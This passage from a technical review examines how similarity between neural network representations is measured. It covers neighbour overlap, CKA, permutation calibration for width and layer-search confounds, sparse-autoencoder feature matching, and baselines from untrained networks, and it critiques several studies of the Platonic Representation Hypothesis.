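Huh and colleagues measured similarity by neighbour overlap in their work on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, with k = 10. They also tested each model on 19 classification tasks, and counted a task as solved if the model reached 80% of the best model's performance. Models that solved more tasks agreed more with each other.

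This is weaker evidence about architecture than one might expect from 78 models, because 61 of them were convolutional networks of two standard designs. Of those 61, 49 were small networks that differed only in their training images, some of which were synthetic. The other 17 models were vision transformers, which probably made up most of the strongest group, so part of the agreement within that group could come from their shared design.

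The second experiment compared language models with vision models on 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. The vision model processed the image, the language model processed the caption, and the researchers reported the best score over all pairs of layers. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models. CLIP, which learned from captions, agreed most with the language models, but its agreement fell after further training to classify images. Longer and more detailed captions also increased agreement.

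The highest overlap between a language model and a vision model was only about 0.16, meaning that the two shared an average of 1.6 of an input's ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 for random lists. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference between the models.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" chose neighbour overlap after CKA had shown only a very weak trend towards convergence, even among models of the same kind. The paper argues that CKA counts the similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, which models may not need to agree about. In a score that combines the two approaches, the trend became clearer as the number of neighbours fell. The argument is plausible, but choosing a score after seeing the results makes the trend less convincing, and later work disputes whether models converge beyond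 local neighbourhoods.

### Sparse features align better than raw activations

In May 2026, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy of MIT asked whether models agree more once an SAE has separated their activations into features. They used six language models, six text-embedding models, six image models and six multimodal models such as CLIP. The multimodal models have separate image and text encoders, so the 24 models gave 30 representations.

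The researchers trained a TopK SAE with 16,384 features for each representation, using captioned photographs from COCO. They kept 32 features active per input for text models, 64 for multimodal models and 128 for image models, and removed features that were extremely common or extremely rare. Every input had two descriptions, the original dense activation and a sparse list of feature strengths. For each kind of description, they computed neighbour overlap with k = 10 and averaged it over ten random samples of 1,000 inputs. This comparison uses only the neighbours of each input, so it doesn't require matching features.

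The sparse descriptions usually agreed more than the dense ones, especially between models with different objectives or modalities. On a second dataset, Visual Genome, Bangachev and colleagues found overlaps from 0.03 to 0.83 for dense activations and from 0.20 to 0.82 for sparse ones. The sparse descriptions raised the lowest overlaps, but they helped little or did slightly worse where models already agreed closely, as language models do with each other.

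With k = 100, the result reversed, and sparse descriptions agreed less than dense ones. A hundred neighbours make up a tenth of each sample, so this version measures broader arrangement. Bangachev and colleagues also decline to interpret CKA for sparse descriptions, because these contain mostly zeros and no negative values, which gives them all a similar geometry whatever the features mean. Sparse coding may also improve neighbour overlap by discarding small variations, even if the features do not correspond to real attributes.

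The researchers then tested whether the features of two models are independent. Let Z₁ and Z₂ hold the feature strengths for the same inputs. The test uses the one-to-one assignment Π that gives the highest score:

score = max over Π of ⟨Z₁, Z₂Π⟩ / ( ‖Z₁‖ · ‖Z₂‖ )

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the products. For the permutation test, the researchers shuffled the inputs of one model and repeated the whole search for the best assignment.

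On COCO, Bangachev and colleagues report scores of 0.25 to 0.89 for the real data and 0.02 to 0.04 after shuffling. The difference was typically thousands of standard deviations, which rules out independence. But shuffled scores hardly vary with so many inputs, so the scores themselves are a better measure of how strong the agreement is. When the researchers counted only whether a feature fired, not how strongly, the real scores fell to between 0.14 and 0.57, so much of the higher agreement comes from features that fire strongly.

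### A theory of shared attributes

Bangachev and colleagues explain these results with a simple model of an activation:

f(x) = A · (z(x) ⊙ m(x)) + error

Here z(x) is a list of ones and zeros marking which attributes input x has, m(x) gives their strengths, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The columns of A are the directions that represent the attributes. The theory assumes that z is the same for every model, while the strengths, directions and errors can differ. An SAE removes the effect of A, which would explain why it helps most when two models were trained very differently.

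The similarity of two inputs is then the sum of contributions from the attributes they share, overlaps between the directions of different attributes, and error. Suppose every photograph has ten attributes of equal strength, and the overlaps and errors together change a similarity by at most 0.1. Two photographs that share four attributes have a similarity of at least 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, while two that share only one have a similarity of at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Every model that meets these conditions will place the first pair closer together than the second. Models can still differ in how they order pairs with similar numbers of shared attributes, and differences in attribute strength can change the overall arrangement of inputs.

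The formal version requires the possible effects of overlap and error to add up to no more than 1. Real dictionaries can far exceed this limit. In dictionaries with 128 active features per input, the average overlap between two directions was roughly 0.02 to 0.04. If the active features are equally strong, the bound on the overlap term is at least 128 × 0.02, or about 2.6. Positive and negative overlaps partly cancel in practice, so the conclusion may still hold, but the proof doesn't apply to these dictionaries.

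Bangachev and colleagues' theory differs from Huh and colleagues' on what models have in common. In Huh and colleagues' idealised world, similarities between activations match a table of how often observations occur together. Bangachev and colleagues object that such a table would cover billions of observations, while the activations they consider have at most 4,096 numbers. Activations that small could reproduce the table only if it had an unusually simple structure, and they know of no evidence that it does. Their own theory has a different weakness as evidence for shared features, because it assumes a common list of attributes.

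If the error term comes from limited training data, models should agree less about rare things. To test this, the researchers gave language models and text-embedding models common English words and measured neighbour overlap in groups of 500. Overlap fell as words became rarer, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of their frequency, which is how statistical error usually depends on sample size. The pattern remained when they used only single-token words or only one part of speech. Two models may therefore disagree about a rare word because neither has seen it often enough, rather than because they represent it in fundamentally different ways.

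### Why similar spaces need not share a feature

Suppose each of two models has two features at right angles. One feature is shared and has identical activations in both models, and the other is unrelated to anything in the other model. If the shared feature has a variance of 100 and the private one a variance of 10, then

CKA = 100² / (100² + 10²) = 0.99

If the variances are swapped, CKA is 10² / (10² + 100²), or 0.01. In both cases the models share exactly one of their two features, and that feature has a correlation of 1 across models. CKA sums squared covariances over all pairs of directions, so a few high-variance directions can determine the result.

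The same problem arises even when two spaces are identical. A layer has a CKA of 1 with itself, yet Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained on the same layer can share fewer than half of their features. A perfect CCA score between layers of equal width would mean that every weighted sum of neurons in one model has an exact counterpart in the other. Model B would then contain the information behind every linear feature of model A, but it could still divide that information into different features, as in the African-animals example.

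Models can also share features when their spaces look different. In the MIT experiments, masked autoencoders, which are image models trained to fill in hidden parts of a picture, had unusually low neighbour overlap with other models. Most of this gap disappeared when sparse features replaced dense activations in the comparison, so the models apparently had much more in common than the dense activations showed.

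A space-level score may not reflect a rare feature. A feature that fires on one input in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of never firing in a test set of 1,000 inputs. If it never fires, the score would be the same whether both models had the feature or only one did.

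## Testing agreement against chance

Two unrelated models can still get a high similarity score. A centered kernel alignment (CKA) of 0.8 might mean that two layers arrange their inputs similarly, or only that the layers are wide and the researcher used few inputs. To tell the difference, researchers need to know what score the same procedure would give for unrelated models.

### Why wide layers agree by accident

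Suppose two layers each have d neurons, and their activations on n inputs are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Linear CKA is ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖). Once the researcher has subtracted each column's average, the typical size of each part follows from counting entries:

- XᵀY has d² entries. Each adds up products of unrelated numbers, so it averages zero, but its square averages n − 1. The numerator is therefore about d²(n − 1).
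- XᵀX has d entries on its diagonal, each close to n − 1, and about d² others whose squares average n − 1. The squares add up to about d(n − 1)² + d²(n − 1), or d(n − 1)(n − 1 + d). YᵀY gives the same total, so this is also the size of the denominator.

Dividing the first by the second gives

CKA ≈ d / (d + n − 1)

Neighbour overlap (mKNN) has a simpler chance level. If the models are unrelated, each of an input's k neighbours in model B is equally likely to be any of the other n − 1 inputs. So the chance that this neighbour is also one of the input's k neighbours in model A is k / (n − 1), regardless of the models' widths.

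| Score for unrelated models | 1,025 inputs | 10,001 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| CKA, width 512 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| CKA, width 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| CKA, width 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10, any width | 0.01 | 0.001 |

With 1,025 inputs, a CKA of 0.5 would be well above chance for layers of width 512 but well below it for layers of width 4,096. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* calls this the width confounder. The paper finds that the chance level of the Procrustes score rises similarly with width, while that of representational similarity analysis (RSA) stays near zero.

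For most real layers the formula overstates the problem. It assumes that activations vary equally in all d directions, whereas a few directions usually carry most of the variance. The same calculation then holds with d replaced by an effective number of directions:

(sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

A layer with one direction of variance 100 and a hundred directions of variance 1 has about 4 effective directions (200² / 10,100). This number varies from layer to layer, so it is safer to estimate the chance level from the activations themselves.

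Width also inflates CKA when two models do have something in common. Suppose each neuron in one layer has a correlation of 0.5 with its counterpart in the other, and everything else is independent. With unlimited inputs, CKA would be 0.25. With 1,025 inputs, it is about 0.50 for layers of width 512 and 0.85 for layers of width 4,096.

### Searching many pairs of layers

Huh and colleagues reported the highest score over all pairs of layers. For two models with 24 layers each, that is the highest of 576 scores. If these scores were independent and normally distributed around the same chance level, the highest would be about 3 standard deviations above that level on average. For two models with two layers each, the highest of four scores would be only about 1 standard deviation above it.

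A deeper model has more layers to compare, so it gets more chances of a high score, although the effect is smaller than it would be if scores from neighbouring layers weren't similar. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* calls this the depth confounder. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so raw CKA could rise with model size even if the models had nothing in common.

### The permutation procedure

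A permutation test estimates the chance level from the researcher's own data. Shuffling the inputs of model B might pair A's activation for a cat with B's activation for a bus. This breaks any real correspondence but leaves the widths, the number of layers and the spread of the activations as they were. The procedure in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* has these steps:

1. Compute the score T for the real pairing exactly as it will appear in the results. If the researcher reports the best of 576 pairs of layers, T is that maximum.
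2. Shuffle the inputs of model B, using one common shuffle for all of its layers.
3. Recompute everything, including the search for the best pair of layers. Shuffling only the winning pair would leave the effect of the search uncorrected.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 K times, typically 200 to 500.
5. Compute p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as T) / (K + 1).
6. Sort the real and shuffled scores together and find the threshold τ that cuts off the top 5%. With 500 shuffles, τ is the 476th of the 501 scores, counting from the lowest.
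7. Compute the calibrated score, (T − τ) / (1 − τ), and replace it with zero if it is negative.
8. When testing many pairs of models, correct the p-values for the number of tests.

The division in step 7 keeps a perfect score at 1 and makes layers of different widths comparable. In the example with a true CKA of 0.25, the measured scores were 0.50 and 0.85, and the chance levels were 0.33 and 0.80. Subtraction alone gives 0.17 and 0.05, which makes the wider layers look less similar. Dividing these differences by 0.67 and 0.20 gives 0.25 both times. Real calibrated scores are slightly lower because τ is slightly above the average chance score.

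However strong the agreement, p cannot fall below 1 / (K + 1), which is about 0.002 with 500 shuffles. This limit can cause problems in step 8. The usual correction for multiple tests, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most 0.05 × (its position) / m, and declares every result up to and including that one significant.

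With 204 pairs of models, a single positive result would need a p-value of at most 0.05 / 204, or about 0.00025, which is too small for 500 shuffles to produce. At least nine pairs would have to reach the smallest p-value possible with 500 shuffles before any of them counted as significant under the procedure. Detecting a single real match would take more than 4,000 shuffles, and detecting five would take a little over 800.

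The test also assumes exchangeability, meaning that if the models were unrelated, any pairing of the inputs would be as likely as the real one. Inputs that come in groups or sequences break this assumption. For example, activations usually change slowly over successive frames of a film, so two unrelated models can both drift over the film and seem to agree. Shuffling the frames freely removes this drift, which sets the chance level too low.

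The remedy is a shuffle that preserves the dependence, such as moving whole scenes. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) applies this idea to models of EEG recordings (electrical signals from the scalp). It shifts one model's sequence of time windows relative to the other's, wrapping the end around to the start. Each sequence keeps almost all of its original order, so slow drift still contributes to the chance scores. With n windows there are only n − 1 such shifts, so the test can include them all.

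### The Platonic measurements after calibration

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* applied this procedure to Huh and colleagues' comparison of language and vision models. It compared 12 language models with 17 vision transformers (204 pairs) on the same 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images. The researchers measured how strongly each type of score correlated with the language models' capability, before and after calibration.

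| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Unbiased CKA has a built-in correction for the small number of inputs. Since it already accounts for width, its score probably falls mostly because of the correction for searching over layers.

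From these results, the paper proposes the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks "are converging to shared local neighborhood relationships". On this view, the representations of more capable models are more alike in which inputs they place close together, but there is little evidence that they are more alike in how they arrange the inputs overall.

All 204 pairs had global similarity, measured by CKA, significantly above chance, and all had significant neighbour overlap. Most of the increase in CKA with capability disappeared, but the remaining correlation of 0.45 for linear CKA is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of calibrated CKA as showing no systematic increase.

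Calibration can also hide real agreement. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that calibrating a maximum over layers can reverse a trend with model size, because the threshold tends to come from the pair of layers with the highest chance level. Suppose two models have only two pairs of layers to compare. The first pair scores 0.5 against a chance level of 0.1, and the second scores 0.6 against a chance level of 0.6. The maximum score and the threshold are both 0.6, so the calibrated score is zero even though the first pair scores well above chance.

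Neighbour overlap avoids this problem because its chance level is the same for every pair of layers. This difference could explain part of the contrast in the table, but it doesn't easily explain the results for unbiased CKA, whose chance level is near zero at any width. One solution would be to calibrate each pair of layers against its own shuffles before taking the maximum, and to do the same inside every shuffle.

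### Neighbours, distances and spanning trees

The Aristotelian hypothesis is that models agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not necessarily on how far apart those neighbours are. The paper's evidence about distances comes from a version of CKA that gives weight only to very close inputs. At the narrowest setting, calibrated agreement fell to about zero.

That test may have had little chance of finding agreement. If activations have length 1, as they usually do in these comparisons, the test gives two neighbouring inputs with a cosine similarity of 0.8 about two billionths of the weight it gives an input compared with itself.

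You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, tested distances more directly on the same number of model pairs and inputs. They gave each shared neighbour partial credit according to how well the two models agreed on its distance:

credit = exp( −|log(distance in A / distance in B)| / t )

Here t sets the tolerance, and the researchers first rescaled each model's distances to a common range. If the two distances differ by 10%, the credit is 0.91 when t is 1, 0.39 when t is 0.1, and almost zero when t is 0.01. At these settings, average calibrated agreement was 86%, 39% and 6% of its level without the distance requirement. The increase with capability also weakened as the tolerance shrank. These results support a distinction between neighbours and distances better than the CKA test alone did.

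You and colleagues also objected to the word "local", because neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways at once. Neighbour overlap uses nearby inputs and ignores distances, while CKA uses all inputs and depends on numerical similarities. To separate the two differences, they used minimum spanning trees to build a global score that ignores distances. A minimum spanning tree joins all n inputs into one network with n − 1 links and the smallest possible total length. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

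After calibration, this score also rose with capability, and it was significant for all 204 pairs. You and colleagues concluded that convergence extends to global structure. But the new score ranked the pairs of models almost exactly as neighbour overlap did, with a rank correlation of 0.968. This is to be expected, because a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. At most two inputs can share such a link, so at least half of the links in any such tree join nearest neighbours.

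In the earlier example of four photographs, both models' trees link the cat with the dog and the car with the bus, and one longer link joins the animals to the vehicles. In model A, that link runs from cat to car or from dog to bus. In model B, it runs from cat to bus or from dog to car. The trees share two of their three links but differ on the only one that connects the two groups. You and colleagues acknowledge that the individual links need not be long, and their result would be more convincing if it held for the long links alone.

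### Strong overall agreement and weak agreement nearby

*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, October 2026) seems to contradict the Aristotelian hypothesis. Wu and Khosla used RSA to compare the distances between sentences in the second-to-last layers of 16 language models, ranging from BERT to Llama and Mistral, on samples of 10,000 sentences from the web. The average score was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but about 0.10 over only the pairs in which one sentence was among the other's 50 nearest neighbours in either model.

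Wu and Khosla report no permutation calibration. This matters little for the 0.53, because RSA over all pairs has a chance level near zero. The 0.10 is harder to interpret, because its chance level is negative. If the two models were unrelated, about half of the selected pairs would be close in model A and at a random distance in model B, and the other half would be the reverse, so pairs that were closer in one model would tend to be farther apart in the other. In an idealised case where neighbours are always the closest pairs in the whole set, the correlation would be −0.6.

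A score of 0.10 is therefore further above chance than it looks, and the gap between 0.10 and 0.53 exaggerates the contrast. Wu and Khosla also ran a version that includes every pair and multiplies together a closeness weight from each model. This version should average about zero for unrelated models. It showed the same rise from nearby to distant pairs and is better evidence for their conclusion.

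The size of a "local" neighbourhood may be another source of conflict, since ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs are the closest 1%. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared the image model DINOv2 with the language model OpenLlama while adding more images and captions to the pool of possible neighbours. The overlap between the models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 in a pool of 1,024 to 0.008 in a pool of 15 million. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two language models, still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger pools.

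When Koepke and colleagues kept k at 1% of the pool as the pool grew, the overlap between images and text remained stable. They argue that the "local" agreement that survived calibration was always coarse and reflects the same broad categories as the global agreement. The overlap also increased with the language model's capability. In a pool of a million, this trend was present when k was 1% of the pool but disappeared when k was 10.

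Image and text representations do still agree at a coarse level. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) aligned image models with language models without any matched image-caption pairs. They grouped each model's inputs into 30 clusters, searched for the pairing of clusters that gave the highest CKA, and then refined the result by rotating one space onto the other. The resulting pairings were not random, as they would have been if the CKA between models came only from layer width.

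On the COCO photographs, an average of 15% of the candidate captions lay closer than the true match, much better than the 50% expected from random guessing. For CLIP, which learned from 400 million matched pairs, the figure was 0.06%. The shared arrangement was therefore good enough to find the right region but usually not the right caption.

| Study | Models compared | Neighbourhood | Main result |
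|---|---|---|---|
| *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* | Vision with language | 10 of 1,024 | Neighbour overlap grows with capability, calibrated CKA much less |
| You and colleagues | Vision with language | 10 of 1,024, and spanning trees | Shared links grow with capability, matching distances less |
| Wu and Khosla | Language with language | 50 of 10,000 | Agreement is weaker nearby than overall |
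| Koepke and colleagues | Mainly vision with language | 10 of up to 15 million | Agreement nearly vanishes in fine neighbourhoods |

Much of the apparent conflict disappears because the studies make different comparisons. Wu and Khosla compare nearby with overall agreement for the same models, whereas the Aristotelian hypothesis is about which kind of agreement grows as models get larger. Suppose two small models score 0.5 overall and 0.1 nearby, and two large ones score 0.5 and 0.2. Overall agreement is stronger in both pairs, but only nearby agreement grows. The studies also use different neighbourhood sizes, which accounts for another part of the conflict.

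The choice of models and inputs also has a large effect, but these results are harder to reconcile. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models detailed captions of photographs and found RSA scores of 0.94 to 0.98 within single categories, even between model families. Wu and Khosla's figure of 0.53 comes from single web sentences and a more varied group of models, many of them much older, with the layer fixed in advance. None of these studies varied the models, the measure and the inputs separately, so we can't tell from them how much each contributes to the difference.

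### Testing overlapping sets of features

Some comparisons produce sets instead of scores. A researcher might list the 50 words that most excite a feature in each model and count how many words the lists share. Suppose N words are available, and the two lists contain a and b of them. If the lists are unrelated, the expected overlap is ab / N, and the probability of exactly i shared words follows the hypergeometric distribution:

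P(i) = C(a, i) · C(N − a, b − i) / C(N, b)

where C(m, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from m. Adding up P(i) from the observed overlap upwards gives the p-value. The chance level for neighbour overlap comes from the same distribution, because two lists of neighbours are also sets drawn from one pool.

Two random lists of 50 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 share 0.25 words on average, and the p-value for three shared words is about 0.002. Three shared words would be good evidence that two features match if the researcher had chosen that pair in advance. But two dictionaries of 1,000 features each form a million pairs, and about 2,000 of these would share at least three words by chance. To keep the chance of even one false match below 5%, the researcher would have to require at least seven shared words.

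The formula also assumes that every word is equally likely to appear in a list. If the features in both models respond only to the same 1,000 common words, the expected overlap is 2.5 words, and the p-value for three shared words rises from 0.002 to about 0.46.

A label permutation test can account for the models' shared preference for common words. The researcher leaves model A's lists alone, swaps the words in model B's lists at random, and counts the overlaps again. Unrestricted swaps would repeat the formula's mistake, because they would turn most of B's common words into rare ones. If the researcher swaps only words of similar frequency, the chance level still reflects the shared preference. The same concern applies to sets of genes.

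Agreement between feature descriptions also needs to be tested against chance. Suppose a researcher matches 200 pairs of features across two models and finds that 60 pairs share a label. If 40% of the features in each model are labeled "punctuation", both features would have that label in about 16% of random pairs, or 32 out of 200. Shuffling the labels among one model's features shows how much agreement all the labels together would produce by chance.

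### Why rejecting "no relation" does not explain the agreement

The hypothesis that two models are unrelated is easy to reject. Even if both models only separate photographs from drawings, shuffling the inputs will lower their agreement, and with enough inputs the p-value will reach its minimum. The test does not distinguish between agreement caused by shared training data, the choice of test inputs or real structure in the world.

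The distance from chance also does not measure how much two models share. In Koepke and colleagues' pool of 1,024 inputs, the models shared 13.5% of their neighbours, about 14 times the chance level. In the pool of 15 million, they shared only 0.8%, but this was about 12,000 times the chance level.

Wu and Khosla's experiments illustrate how many things can produce a score above chance. Language models agreed on lists of made-up words with an average RSA of 0.31, not far below the 0.38 for lists of real words. In another test, Wu and Khosla gave one model "The president advised the doctor" and the other "The doctor advised the president". Swaps of this kind hardly changed the agreement, so it came largely from the words rather than from who did what. Adding or removing a negation lowered the score much more, from 0.43 to 0.18.

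A more restricted shuffle can test a more specific explanation. For instance, the researcher can shuffle photographs only within categories, swapping dogs only with other dogs. The chance scores then still include agreement about the categories, so a significant result shows that the models also agree about differences within a category.

| Shuffle | What the chance scores still include | What a significant result rules out |
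|---|---|---|
| All inputs freely | Width, number of layers, spread of activations | No relation at all |
| Whole blocks, or one sequence slid against the other | Also grouping or slow drift | Coincidental grouping or drift |
| Inputs within a category | Also agreement about categories | Agreement about categories alone |
| Words of similar frequency | A shared preference for common words | That preference alone |

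Each of these shuffles rules out one rival explanation. None can rule out shared training data, because they rearrange the test inputs and leave the trained models unchanged.

Significant similarity also doesn't confirm a particular correspondence between two models. Suppose a researcher finds a linear map meant to carry features from model A to model B. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) points out that CKA doesn't involve the map, so replacing the map with a randomly rotated one would destroy the correspondence but leave CKA unchanged.

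The paper tests such maps by intervening on Pythia language models. The researchers changed model A's activation at one position, used the map to make the corresponding change in model B, and compared the effects on the two models' outputs. A similarity-based criterion accepted 12 of 20 null cases, where no genuine correspondence existed. The intervention test rejected every null case and accepted the genuine map in all four settings.

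## Agreement produced by untrained networks and shared test inputs

Two networks with random weights can pass a permutation test without having learned anything. Both process the same test inputs, and both usually give similar activations to inputs that resemble each other. Shuffling one network's inputs destroys this agreement, so the real pairing scores well above the shuffled ones.

### How random weights preserve similarity

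Suppose a layer has d neurons, and its weights are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/d. For two inputs x and y of length 1, the dot product of their activations averages x · y, with a typical error of

√( (1 + (x · y)²) / d )

If two photographs have a dot product of 0.9, their activations in a random layer of 1,024 neurons have a dot product of about 0.9 ± 0.04. A second random network gives nearly the same value. CKA compares tables of these dot products, so it will be close to 1 even though no neuron in one network corresponds to a neuron in the other. Setting negative activations to zero changes the dot products, but in a wide layer, inputs that were more alike still tend to have more similar activations.

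An untrained language model gives each token a random vector, so "dog" is no closer to "puppy" than to "tax". But sentences that share many words still get similar activations. Two untrained models can therefore agree on which sentences are alike without containing any information about meaning.

### Untrained models that agree more than trained ones

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models with untrained versions of the same models. They used last-token activations on 800 problems, 200 from each of four benchmarks. The average CKA was 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones.

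The CKA scores are hard to interpret. With 800 inputs and a width of 4,096, unrelated activations that vary equally in all directions would score about 0.84 by chance. Training doesn't change a layer's width, but it can change how many directions carry most of the variance, so the chance level may differ between trained and untrained models. Scores also vary by layer. In the same paper, trained models scored 0.944 at middle layers and 0.917 at deep ones, both above the 0.864 for untrained models.

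Neighbour overlap is better evidence because width does not inflate it. With five neighbours, it was 0.592 between untrained models and 0.435 between trained ones, while chance would give about 0.006. Two models that separated the prompts only by which of the four benchmarks they came from would score about 0.025. The overlap between untrained models must therefore have reflected finer details of the prompts, such as which words the prompts shared.

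Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, found the same reversal in CKA but not in neighbour overlap. Between Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5, CKA fell from 0.81 before training to about 0.01 after it, while neighbour overlap rose from 0.05–0.06 to 0.18–0.30. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the reversal to a few very large activations that dominate CKA in trained models. The high untrained CKA could also result from the models' widths. If the scores come from the 48 words in the study's 24 word pairs, unrelated activations of these widths could score about 0.95.

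The two studies' results on neighbour overlap differ, probably because of their inputs. Usama and Chang's prompts share many words, so networks with random weights have some similarity to preserve. Cárdenas Piepereit used word pairs chosen to look different from each other, which left little similarity to preserve.

*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) reported a comparable result in neuroscience, where an untrained image network matched activity in the human visual cortex better than a trained one did. The paper now carries a notice that this result is not robust to the choice of analysis.

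### Whether trained models inherit the agreement

Usama and Chang conclude that training makes initially similar models diverge, and that the remaining agreement comes from shared architecture and data statistics. Their scores don't establish this, because two untrained models might agree about which prompts share words, while two trained models agree about which prompts share a topic. The agreement about words could be stronger even if the agreement about topics didn't result from it.

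Comparing trained models with untrained ones is a more direct test. If trained models agree only because they preserve similarities between inputs, they should also agree with untrained models, which preserve the same similarities.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, made this comparison with 162 vision models. They split each model's representation into 50 dimensions and scored each dimension by how consistently it recurred in other models, with 0 as the chance level. The trained models had a median score of 0.22, while untrained networks, raw pixels and random noise all scored close to zero, so input similarity alone can't explain the agreement in these vision models.

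The separation is less clear in language models. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) measured neighbour overlaps of 0.2 to 0.4 between trained and untrained models, so some input similarity may survive training. It also found that untrained vision models agreed much more within an architecture family than across families. The baseline for comparing a transformer with a convolutional network should therefore be the agreement between an untrained transformer and an untrained convolutional network.

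| Source and score | Both untrained | One trained | Both trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usama and Chang, neighbour overlap | 0.592 | not reported | 0.435 |
| Cárdenas Piepereit, neighbour overlap | 0.05–0.06 | not reported | 0.18–0.30 |
| *To Align or Not To Align*, vision, neighbour overlap | 0.83 within a family, 0.54 across | much lower | not reported |
| *To Align or Not To Align*, text, neighbour overlap | 0.4–0.8 within a family, 0.35 across | 0.2–0.4 | not reported |

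*The Platonic Defense* (2026) reports the opposite of Usama and Chang's result, with trained encoders aligning 30 to 100 times more strongly than their untrained counterparts. Because baselines vary this much, researchers have to measure their own, using the same architectures, inputs and score as in their study, rather than borrow one from another study.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

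Random weights can also preserve individual features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, explain this with a simple model. Suppose an input is a sum of a few feature directions, x = Dz, where most of the numbers in z are zero. Multiplying by random weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but z is the same, so an SAE might recover the same features from the output as from the input.

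Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described a sample of the features, using examples of text that activated each one. The researchers scored each description by how well it predicted which tokens activated the feature. In many settings, the scores for trained and random models were similar, especially in the larger models. When the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance. The features in the random models therefore depended on each token having a consistent vector.

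Most of these features were simple. In one randomised model, a feature fired on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and the company name "Stark Raving Solutions". Features in the random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues claim only that average description scores can't show whether SAEs find more in trained models. They also note that earlier work on chess-playing models found much more meaningful structure after training. Chess may differ from language because a useful concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be sparse in the input.

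This affects the comparison between Pythia and Mamba, where the closest matches were mostly single-token features. The two models share a tokenizer, so even untrained copies might both yield a "Stark" feature, with a correlation near 1 between the two. Wang and colleagues' baseline would not detect this because it used a random SAE on the trained Mamba. Training ordinary SAEs on untrained copies of both models would provide a stricter baseline.

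Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) and left the language model intact. In one version, each dictionary entry had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These SAEs nearly matched ordinary ones on feature description quality (0.88 against 0.90) and on tests that edit facts in the model.

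This version still allows some learning. The sum of 0.8 times a random unit vector and 0.6 times a perpendicular learned unit vector satisfies the rule, so an entry can have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature. When the researchers froze the dictionary completely, the explained variance of one SAE type fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The experiment is better evidence that the usual tests are too easy than that SAEs learn nothing. Korznikov and colleagues also observed that dictionary entries in ordinary SAEs stay near their starting values, so it is more important to use different seeds for the two SAEs in a comparison.

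They also tested the four types of SAE on artificial data with 3,200 known features. When the features occurred at realistic frequencies, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the types recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. A comparison based on SAEs may therefore provide little evidence about rare features, whether or not the models share them.

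### Subtracting input similarity

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, proposed removing the similarity of the inputs before comparing models. Let K be a model's table of similarities between inputs, and K₀ the same table for the raw inputs, such as pixel values. The method finds the multiple of K₀ that best fits K and subtracts it:

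K′ = K − αK₀, where α = ⟨K, K₀⟩ / ⟨K₀, K₀⟩

The researcher does this for both models and computes CKA from the corrected tables.

For example, suppose each model's table is three times the input table plus a remainder, where the input table and the remainder are perpendicular and both have length 1. If the two models' remainders are unrelated, CKA is 0.90. If the remainders have a cosine similarity of 0.5, CKA is 0.95. After the correction, the scores are 0 and 0.5, so the gap between the two cases grows from 0.05 to 0.5.

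Cui and colleagues demonstrated the problem on the first layer of an image network, using 20 photographs. Two networks randomised with heavy noise had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and its own fine-tuned version. After the correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the fine-tuned pair 0.72.

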